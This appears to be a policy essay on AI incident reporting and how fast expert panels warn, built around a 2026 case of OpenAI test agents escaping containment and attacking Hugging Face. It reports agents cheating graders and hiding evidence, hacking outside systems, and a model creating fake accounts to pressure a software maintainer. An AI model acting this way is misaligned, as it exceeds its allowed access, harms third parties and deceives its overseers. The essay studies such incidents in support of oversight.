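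Few readers seem to have noticed that the brief offers options rather than advice. The UN's own news service titled its story, which Global Issues republished, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Panel member Qinghua Lu had made this reading easy by saying in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The Panel also cautiously suggested that countries may come to share responsibility for AI safety as a security problem, instead of leaving it to companies alone. Hindustan Times turned this into a claim that AI safety must no longer be treated as merely a corporate matter, in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

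The Panel's restraint therefore achieved less than the Panel might have hoped. Officials who wanted advice will have found only a list of what other industries do, and governments that dislike advice from the UN will still have read that it gave some.

### Who agreed to it

The brief reportedly adapts an article by two of the Panel's members, one of them a co-chair. If so, the Panel took 26 days to turn an existing text into a Panel document. Adapting a text is a sensible way to work in a hurry, and it is much easier than getting 40 experts to agree on an explanation from scratch.

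The role of the other 38 members is unclear. The press release attributes the findings to the Panel as a whole ("The Panel finds"), and no UN office reviewed or approved them. Neither the press release nor the web page states who approved the text, whether every member read a draft, how long they had, whether they voted or whether anyone disagreed. By contrast, the Panel had claimed broad consensus for its preliminary report.

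This matters more because the Panel's first brief is about loss of control, a long-standing concern of Bengio's. He may well be right, and an actual break-in was an obvious choice of topic. But a sceptical government will want to know whether the economists, doctors and lawyers on the Panel examined the argument or merely let it through. The Panel could have answered that with one paragraph on the review. In July, Tucker and colleagues had complained in Tech Policy Press that the Panel had yet to demonstrate its independence, and such a paragraph would have been an easy way to start doing so.

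The Panel labelled the text an "advance unedited version" and said it was publishing early so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's high-level week. Critics of the preliminary report saw the political calendar as a constraint on scientists, but this time it seems to have sped the Panel up. In a small sign of haste, Lu's statement in the press release contains the same long sentence twice.

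Publishing first and editing later suits a warning, if the editing happens. The Panel says it will post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones there, so readers should be able to see what has changed. This could work well for incidents, because first accounts are often partly wrong.

### A warning, or an analysis of someone else's discovery

The brief can be read as a warning about future systems. The Panel describes a danger, explains why it expects that danger to grow as agents become more capable, and addresses leaders who still have time to act. The attack on Hugging Face was over, but nobody had yet permanently lost control of a more powerful agent.

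On the other reading, the Panel analysed an event that others had found and explained. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, OpenAI traced it to its own tests, and METR and Redwood studied what the agents were doing. The OECD's automatic monitor has an entry on the incident, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, two months before the brief. In August a journalist had already called the incident "a massive, blaring warning shot" in Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* (2026). On its web page, the Panel describes the incident itself as the warning, "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet".

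A panel can reasonably confirm what others have already discovered, as the Ozone Trends Panel did. But that panel could draw on flights into the ozone hole that had tested the rival explanations. The UN Panel had no new measurements and worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research.

The Panel had rival explanations to weigh. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents had looked for the test's solutions in order to cheat. METR found that agents most often joined in because they were curious about the scoring system and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. The passage that Common Dreams quotes gives a simpler account, in which the agents pursued "cheating" and went to "extreme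 lengths to conceal the evidence".

The difference between the two accounts matters for the Panel's argument. If OpenAI is right, a misunderstanding helped start the incident, and greater competence can reduce misunderstandings. A more capable agent might have realised that it had already passed. On METR's account, the agents were trying to exploit the scoring, so a more capable agent might have exploited it more effectively. The incident is worrying either way, because the agents broke rules and hid their actions. But the accounts suggest different fixes, and a panel of independent experts was well placed to judge which account the evidence supported.

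The second reading fits the brief better. The brief's most useful addition to OpenAI's report is the observation that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The brief does warn governments that the danger is growing and explains why, but it leaves them to work out who should do what, and by when.

### Responses

Guterres issued a statement of support the same day and encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Panel needs these experts because they see failures before anyone else, but an invitation doesn't oblige them to bring evidence. That day, 22 countries also adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, though they must have negotiated most of it before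 reading the brief.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking on the sidelines of the Assembly, rejected what he described as an AI company's request for freedom from liability: "We will not do that." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attacked a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development. Neither was responding to the Panel, whose argument about training seems to have got little attention in a week when company heads were making more dramatic claims. Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The time frame makes his warning easier to act on and, if he is wrong, easier to refute.

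Salvaggio objected in July that the Panel described AI as if nobody made it, and the same objection applies to the press release for the brief. The Panel writes there that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", without saying who overlooked them, and that training methods lead agents to adopt goals, without mentioning who chooses those methods. The brief's title names OpenAI, but a government deciding whom to regulate needs to know which failures were OpenAI's, which were Hugging Face's and which are common to the whole industry.

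Researchers have begun to cite the brief, sometimes without having read the full text. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, released in October, states that the full document could not be retrieved and that it relied on the Panel's web page and a published summary instead. At the end of September, the Panel listed no revision of the 21 September version and no second brief.

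## National AI institutes and the proposed international oversight body

The UN Panel based its brief on what two companies and two groups of invited investigators had published. Some governments have a more direct source of evidence because they run institutes that test advanced models, often before public release.

### How the British institute gets its evidence

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, is the best-funded of these bodies. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. No law requires developers to give it anything, but The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the main developers provide models before release under voluntary agreements. Staff then measure what a model can do and how well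 its safeguards hold.

The AI Security Institute publishes findings on particular models and a broader Frontier AI Trends Report. It can also publish quickly, as it did in the summer of 2026 after a failure of its own. From 25 to 28 July, its staff tested how well models from OpenAI and Anthropic could hack. The institute reports that on the last day its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

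In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed, and the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, mentions no known real-world harm.

The testers had made this easier. They had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled some safeguards and not told the agents what was off limits online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. An OpenAI spokesperson says in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the two sides had different expectations of how such tests would run.

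The institute briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day and published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. That was faster than the UN Panel's 67 days, probably because the institute's own staff held the records and no outside experts had to agree on the text. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which examines why Mythos 5 ignored its limits, did not come out until 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. Other testers needed only the first report to know to check their internet connections, but developers who want to change how they train models need the second.

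The timing suggests that faster warnings alone would not prevent such accidents. The tests began four days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The institute's staff were as well qualified as almost anyone to understand that warning, yet they still gave agents with reduced safeguards access to the internet, and a similar accident followed. They may have trusted their monitoring, and OpenAI's detailed report was still a month away.

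### The network of institutes

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded an international network of national AI institutes. China was not a founding member. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members have run joint tests, starting with a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. Later rounds covered how well safeguards work in different languages, and how agents handle sensitive data and hacking tasks. The members mainly wanted to learn whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same test, since small differences in translation or set-up can change a score. An observatory would also need comparable results. But anyone can download Llama, so testing it does not reveal what companies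 keep private.

### When the White House objected

The United States was a founding member of the network, but this did not protect Britain's access to American models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

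Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American officials had already finished testing it.

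The administration lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to secure it. The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

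The interruption lasted about six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1, and the institute kept some access throughout. But it showed that the institute's access depends on the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's government. American officials have the most reason to refuse when a model is unusually good at hacking, because they want time to repair their own systems. Access is therefore least reliable for the models most likely to require a warning.

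Britain also needs time to fix weaknesses in its systems. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible ones. If a country receives a model later, it starts such repairs later, and most countries have no institute to receive models.

### How long incidents stay private

Several of the year's incidents took months to come out, as the table shows. The delays run from the first day of each incident.

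| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days |
| Agents act without permission in the UK institute's tests | 25–28 July | The institute published a report on 4 August | 10 days |
| An OpenAI agent gains access to an Australian government portal | 18 June | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
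| Claude models break into three companies during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest tests |
| An incident occurs in a test of Google's Gemini | May | Google confirmed it in September | Three to five months |

The two delays were short because Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack and the British institute answers to a government. In the other cases, outsiders depended on the developer for information. Two of the companies that Claude models broke into learned of it from Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Because a company may not notice that an agent has been inside its systems, victims of AI incidents are a less reliable source of reports than patients in an outbreak, who know that they are ill.

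The developer may also be unaware of an incident. Anthropic found its three cases by examining more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. Some of the delay may arise because companies have not looked, rather than because they decided to stay quiet. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident will not fix this, so developers would also need a duty to search their records regularly.

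In the Australian case, earlier reporting might have given other organisations time to prepare. The agent gained access to the portal 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed at once and told the public within 15 days, other organisations would have known eight days before the attack that its agents could get into outside systems. That is enough time to review who has access to a server, though perhaps not to rebuild it. Instead, the public learned about the portal in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency.

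### Who would have to tell whom

Governments, companies and scientists have proposed or adopted several ways to bring such evidence out sooner:

| Measure | Who tells whom | How soon | What compels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models tell the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Law, with fines |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts working at a company see the evidence themselves | As the work happens | Companies' own promises |
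| US–China incident channel | The two governments tell each other | No deadline announced | The two governments' agreement |
| Leaders' call of 21 September | Governments share reports of serious incidents | No deadline | Nothing |
| Scientists' letter of 13 October | Companies tell a new international body, and the reports eventually become public | No deadline | Nothing yet, though the signatories want a duty to report |
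| Guterres's call of 23 November | Countries share information on serious incidents and near misses | A framework within a year | Nothing |

Of these measures, only the EU's is law. California has a similar law, which gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The United States has no federal law specifically for these models, as NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports.

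Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets the reporting deadlines. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from when they learn their model was involved. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

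Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. It may be sufficient for regulators in Europe once harm has occurred. But the failed attacks in the British institute's tests would probably not count as a serious incident, although other testers could learn a lot from them. The Act also does not require the AI Office to share reports with governments outside the EU.

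Evaluators embedded in AI companies would handle near misses better, because they would see failed attacks in the records whether or not the attacks did any damage. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. How much this helps the public depends on what the evaluators may publish without the company's permission. If the company must approve everything they publish, their work will mostly inform the company.

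The incident channel that the American government announced on 25 September could carry news quickly between the United States and China, the governments with the most influence over leading developers. It does not help other governments, which might be the victims of an incident. Such a channel would not have helped Australia in June. Writing in IPS Journal, a former OECD official calls for a wider international body to have an emergency mechanism of this kind and mandatory risk registries.

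### The proposed international body

The first of the autumn's appeals for such a body was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), led by Finland and Norway. Its 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission, though news reports counted 22 countries. The signatories want companies to let qualified evaluators assess their models before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

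Convening states is a modest response and, unlike an automatic measure, leaves room for judgement. But someone has to tell the institution that a model has reached the level in question, and the signatories do not say how soon a developer should report this.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Poland did not sign the call to keep AI under human control, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take it up. These smaller groups might agree faster, but most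 countries that an AI incident could harm do not belong to them.

The scientists' letter of 13 October is more specific about incidents. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and about 400 others from 34 countries signed it at first, and there were 499 signatories by 19 October. They advise anyone testing a model that can carry out cyberattacks to start by air gapping it, or cutting it off from outside networks. They also want an international body to develop standards for safely giving such models more access and to record every containment failure. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes their demand that such incidents "must be reported to the body and eventually made public".

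"Failure of containment" is a better trigger for a report than harm, because it includes near misses and is easier to establish. Testers can usually tell from their records whether an agent reached a system outside the test, but may need months to learn what damage it did. The demand's only deadline is "eventually", and a registry that opened after two years would help researchers but come too late to serve as a warning. The body could instead receive a short report within days, alert organisations at risk immediately, and publish the full account once they had repaired their systems.

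The letter has no legal force, as Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) notes, and governments would still need to create the body. The same article mentions a Canadian idea for a "technology stability board" that would assess models. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts in September.

At the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres also asked governments to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year. He said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), before the one-year deadline.

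The summit's organisers wanted common methods that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. The same article reports that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could receive a prompt and complete incident report and still be unable to respond.

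### Sovereignty, secrecy and commercial interest

President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules, but it supports incident reporting, which is one of the easier ways to understand a technology.

The proposals also vary in how much sovereignty countries would give up. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) uses "regulator" in its headline, but the signatories mainly describe a body that sets standards and keeps a registry. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compares the proposal to air accident investigations, which help the whole industry learn from accidents. He told Australia's ABC that countries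 could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same rules.

His answer addresses the fear of a single rulebook, but not the problem of a government that wants to control information. If the White House can ask companies to withhold models from a close ally's testers, it could also ask them to withhold incident reports from an international body. The former OECD official suggests adopting "consensus minus one", the rule used for country assessments under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, so that the country under review can't block the result alone. This would make it easier to agree on a finding about a powerful member, but wouldn't make that member join or hand over evidence.

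Security is a better reason for keeping some details private. Criminals can learn how to break into a server from a full account of how an agent did it. That justifies withholding the method until the victim has repaired the weakness, but it seldom justifies hiding the break-in itself. The scientists' proposal needs a list, like the one in WHO's rules, of the cases in which confidentiality lapses. Otherwise, companies and governments could cite security to delay disclosure indefinitely.

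Companies also have a commercial reason to delay reporting, but a reporting duty that also applied to their rivals would remove much of it. Such a duty would have to cover developers in several countries. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also got past the restrictions of a test environment and copied answers from a public website. The September White House accord, in which six American companies accepted voluntary safety measures, would not have covered that case.

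### Whether these are engineering failures

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The evidence partly supports him. A partner of Anthropic left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and the British testers left theirs connected on purpose. The signatories themselves call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

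Even if LeCun is right, the case for a registry remains strong, because several AI companies made much the same mistake within a few months. Aviation authorities collect reports of loose bolts and misread instruments even though they don't believe aircraft threaten humanity. LeCun's view does weaken the case for a powerful new agency, because companies can fix a bad network connection without a treaty.

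But an open connection explains only how an agent could reach a stranger's software project, not why Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on the maintainer. The British institute treats that as a separate failure in how reliably the model respects its limits, and Anthropic ran its own analysis of the same question. A registry that recorded only the faulty connection would omit this second failure. To help settle the dispute with LeCun, companies would have to report what their agents tried to do as well as how they got out.

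## How much delay agreement adds to a warning

Even if companies reported every incident promptly, a panel's members would still have to agree on what the reports meant. The table shows how long a panel, or the official in charge, took to speak after a danger or a new capability became public.

| Case | Who saw the signal first | When it became public | When a panel or its head spoke | Gap | Agreement required |
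|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | British staff at Halley | 16 May 1985 | 15 March 1988 | 34 months | Among the panel's scientists |
| Faster flow of ice into the sea | Satellite researchers | Shortly before 2007 | 2007 | A few years at most | Line-by-line approval by governments |
| Ebola in West Africa | Health workers in Guinea | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | None, the Director-General decides |
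| COVID-19 | Doctors in Wuhan | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | None, the Director-General decides |
| Test results of OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | About 40 days | None, Bengio signed the note alone |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 67 days | Not stated |

Stricter rules on agreement did not consistently mean longer delays. WHO's Director-General needed nobody's consent to declare an emergency over Ebola, yet took twice as long to do so as the UN Panel's 40 members took to respond to the Hugging Face case. The IPCC has the strictest rule and mentioned the faster-moving ice fairly quickly, though it left that danger out of the range people quote.

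Much of the delay came from waiting for evidence. Ozone researchers needed two expeditions to test their rival explanations, and the UN Panel had no detailed account from OpenAI for 41 of its 67 days. OpenAI was also slow to notice the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, it detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had told the public.

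These cases therefore can't show how much time agreement itself costs. A calculation can isolate that cost, but only with invented numbers.

### Waiting for forty experts

Suppose a danger is real, and 40 experts each become convinced of it independently, after a random time that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of six months. An expert who is still unconvinced after a year is then as likely to be convinced in the next week as one who began considering the danger yesterday. The example is illustrative, since nobody has measured these times on a real panel.

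While all 40 are unconvinced, any of them could be the first to change their mind, so the first takes only 6/40 of a month on average, or under five days. Then 39 remain, and the next takes 6/39 of a month. Adding up these waits gives the average time until *k* experts are convinced:

6 × (1/40 + 1/39 + … + 1/(41 − *k*)) months

For a majority of 21, the sum stops at 1/20 and the wait is about 4.4 months. For 36 experts, it stops at 1/5 and the wait is 13.2 months. For all 40, it runs to 1/1 and the wait is 25.7 months. The last four experts account for 12.5 of those months, because the wait for the next expert grows as fewer remain.

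Now suppose there is no danger, but each of the 40 experts has a 10% chance of being wrongly alarmed, again independently. The chance that nobody is alarmed is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or 1.5%. If any one member could issue a warning, the panel would raise a false alarm 98.5% of the time. The table adds two rules that require more than one member to agree but less than a majority.

| Members who must agree | Average wait when the danger is real | Chance of a false alarm when it is not |
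|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5 days | 98.5% |
| 5 | 0.8 months | 37% |
| 10 | 1.7 months | 0.5% |
| 21 | 4.4 months | Under one in a billion |
| 36 | 13.2 months | Lower still |
| 40 | 25.7 months | Lower still |

In this example, agreement from a quarter of the panel is enough. Ten members would almost never all be wrong at once, and requiring more adds months of delay but barely reduces the risk of error.

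### When experts share evidence and mistakes

Real experts do not form their views independently, since they read the same papers and talk to each other. Suppose that all 40 must first wait for one company to publish a report, which takes five months on average, and that each then needs an average of one more month to be convinced. Each expert still takes six months on average. The first is convinced after about 5 months, a majority after 5.7, 36 after 7.2 and all 40 after 9.3. Waiting for unanimity instead of a majority now adds less than four months, compared with 21 months when the experts were independent.

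When evidence reached the experts separately, at least one of them knew about it within days. Now no one on the panel sees it until the company discloses it. Faster disclosure would save a lot of time in this case, far more than changing the voting rule would.

Shared errors also change the chance of a false alarm. If all 40 experts rely on a single test that has a 10% chance of misleading everyone, the chance of a false alarm is 10% under every rule in the table. That is much lower than the 98.5% for the one-member rule with independent errors, but requiring unanimity no longer gives more protection than relying on one expert, because a faulty result misleads all 40.

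AI panels are probably closer to this second version, since a few companies hold most of the evidence. Tucker and colleagues complain in Tech Policy Press that the UN Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers, including benchmark scores. If those scores are misleading, broad agreement among the Panel's members will not reveal it. Agreement may therefore delay an AI panel less than the basic calculation suggests, but it may also be worth less.

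Research on combining judgements supports the emphasis on separate evidence. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that the average of many forecasters' probabilities tends to be too close to 50%, and that moving it further away improved accuracy. For example, if three experts begin at 50% and each finds a different piece of independent evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces would be about 93% sure. If all three experts had read the same report instead, 70% would be right.

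Discussion can help or harm a group's estimates. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had groups of five discuss the questions and agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. But when Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let 144 students see each other's estimates but not discuss them, the estimates moved closer together and became no more accurate overall. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so they are a weak guide to unprecedented dangers. Still, they suggest that a panel should collect its members' estimates privately, have them exchange reasons in small groups, and then ask for their estimates again.

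### How sure to be before warning

Counting convinced experts leaves open how sure each of them should be. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of a miss. A body that warns can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *C*, because it pays for a false alarm only if there is no danger. A body that stays silent can expect to lose *p* × *L*. Warning is the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

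*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the body should warn once the probability passes 1%.

The IPCC's term "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, is useful for describing a finding but is a poor threshold for deciding whether to warn about a disaster. By the same formula, a panel should wait for that probability only if a false alarm does nearly twice as much harm as a miss. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, a panel that stays silent at a probability of 60% accepts an expected harm of 59.4 units to avoid one of 0.4.

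The formula also shows how much stronger the evidence must be for a costlier request. If checking a test environment's internet connection costs 1, withdrawing a popular product might cost 50, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 34%. These figures assume that a warning prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold for checking the connection would rise from 1% to about 2%.

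Panel members may need to agree only on which side of the threshold a number lies, not on the number itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 169 people, about half of them experts and half forecasters with strong records, estimated various risks to humanity. They argued in teams and could earn money for persuasive reasoning. The median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters, and the debate did little to narrow the gap.

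With a threshold of 1%, these groups would disagree about whether to warn. But extinction is far worse than most losses. If a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1%. Both groups' estimates would be above that, so waiting for them to settle their eightfold difference would gain nothing.

### What repeated false alarms cost

A threshold of 1% means most warnings will be false. If a panel issued 100 warnings at exactly that probability, it should expect 99 false alarms, and people might stop listening.

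Research on weather warnings gives this worry some support. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found in a survey that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted it less, whether they blamed false alarms or missed tornadoes. This suggests that a panel can also lose trust by staying silent about a danger that turns out to be real.

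Other studies found milder effects. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) interviewed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier unnecessary evacuation orders had little effect on their decisions to leave. In a laboratory study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people received advice on whether to salt roads before a possible frost. They followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but giving them the probability of frost improved their compliance and their decisions.

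The studies cover households and volunteers. Governments and developers get fewer warnings and have staff to check them, so false alarms may bother them less. But an official who has to publicly defend acting on a false alarm may remember it longer. Criticism of a false alarm can also make the people who issue warnings more timid, as happened at WHO between swine flu and Ebola.

The formula can count lost trust as part of the harm from a false alarm. If each false alarm did ten units of damage to the panel's credibility on top of its direct harm of 1, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%, which is still far below "likely". LeClerc and Joslyn's result also suggests that a panel could protect trust more easily by stating the probability. A panel that announces a 5% danger hasn't been proved wrong when nothing happens, although it would be if nothing happened after almost every warning it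 put at 90%.

### Ways to warn sooner

The scientific panel that advises on the European Union's AI Act can send a "qualified alert" about a model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises developers. An alert needs at least a simple majority of the members rather than consensus, under the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The panel has up to 60 experts, appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Adding members makes unanimity slower but hardly delays a majority. With the invented mean of six months, 31 out of 60 experts would take 4.3 months to agree, about the same as 21 out of 40, while all 60 would take 28 months.

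An alert has a better chance of leading to action than a published report, because the experts must give reasons for it and it goes to officials with legal powers over developers. The panel first met in person on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. To issue an alert quickly, the panel would have to vote between regular meetings.

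#### Publishing the spread of views

A panel could also publish each member's estimate without names, so that members would have to agree only on the question. Suppose 30 members put a danger at 0.2% and ten put it at 10%. The median is 0.2%, but the average is 2.65%, so a body with a 1% threshold would warn only if it used the average. Publishing either figure alone would hide the fact that a quarter of the panel is seriously worried.

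Minority statements would add the dissenting members' reasons. Tucker and colleagues argue that disagreement is normal among 40 experts from different fields and regions, and that the UN Panel's value lies in making it visible. The IPCC is a partial precedent. Bommasani notes that its reports may describe alternative interpretations supported by smaller groups of authors. A panel could let any ten members publish a warning immediately, labelled with the number of members who support it, and the others could reply later. This would work best if the ten had different sources, because ten people repeating one company's claim provide only one piece of evidence.

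#### Agreeing in advance

Members can also settle their disagreements before there is a signal. If they decide in March that a certain event requires a public notice within seven days, they don't need to debate its importance when it happens in July, so the time they spent agreeing doesn't reduce the lead time.

Choosing the event that should trigger a warning is difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that many companies' danger thresholds use phrases too vague to enforce consistently, such as "meaningful uplift", which means real help to someone making a biological weapon. California's law is more exact about harm, and defines a catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but a warning has to come before such harm occurs. An AI agent reaching a system outside its test would be a clearer trigger. No list of triggers will include every danger,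 so a panel would still need a way to respond to surprises. It would also need a person to check each event before the notice goes out.

#### Using several risk models

A risk model traces the steps from an AI capability to a harm and estimates the probability of each step. At the 2026 workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 22 experts discussed how to build such models, and a view emerged that the field should expect to use several. Confidence increases when models with different assumptions give similar results, and any differences show which assumptions matter most.

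Suppose three teams estimate the yearly probability of a certain attack at 0.5%, 2% and 6%. A panel could report that two of the three results, and their average of 2.8%, exceed a threshold of 1%, without deciding which team is right. Two teams can also differ widely on the expected damage but agree that one safeguard would help more than another, and a minister may need only that ranking.

The workshop paper compares this approach with weather forecasting, where forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well. That isn't yet possible for AI catastrophes, because there are no past ones to test the models against. The teams may also make the same mistakes. Many models assume the steps of an attack are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Some teams use language models to simulate experts, so the estimates come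 from the kind of system under assessment.

Each model also includes only the scenarios its builders thought of, so many models probably underestimate the total risk. An estimate above the threshold can still justify a warning, but one below it is weak evidence of safety.

#### A small, fast group

The UN Panel could probably create a small alert group without a new mandate, since the UN General Assembly resolution already allows working groups and briefs. But making a group smaller doesn't by itself make it much faster. If members still take six months on average to be convinced, convincing three out of five would take 4.7 months, slightly longer than convincing 21 out of 40.

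The gain comes from giving the group more time and better evidence. If its members worked on alerts full time and each took a month on average to be convinced, three out of five would be convinced in about 24 days. If each had a 10% chance of error and their errors were independent, the group would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. The full panel could then confirm, correct or withdraw the alert in its next report. The group would need members with different backgrounds and a rule preventing the co-chairs from choosing only people who share their views.

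### Whether anyone listens to a divided panel

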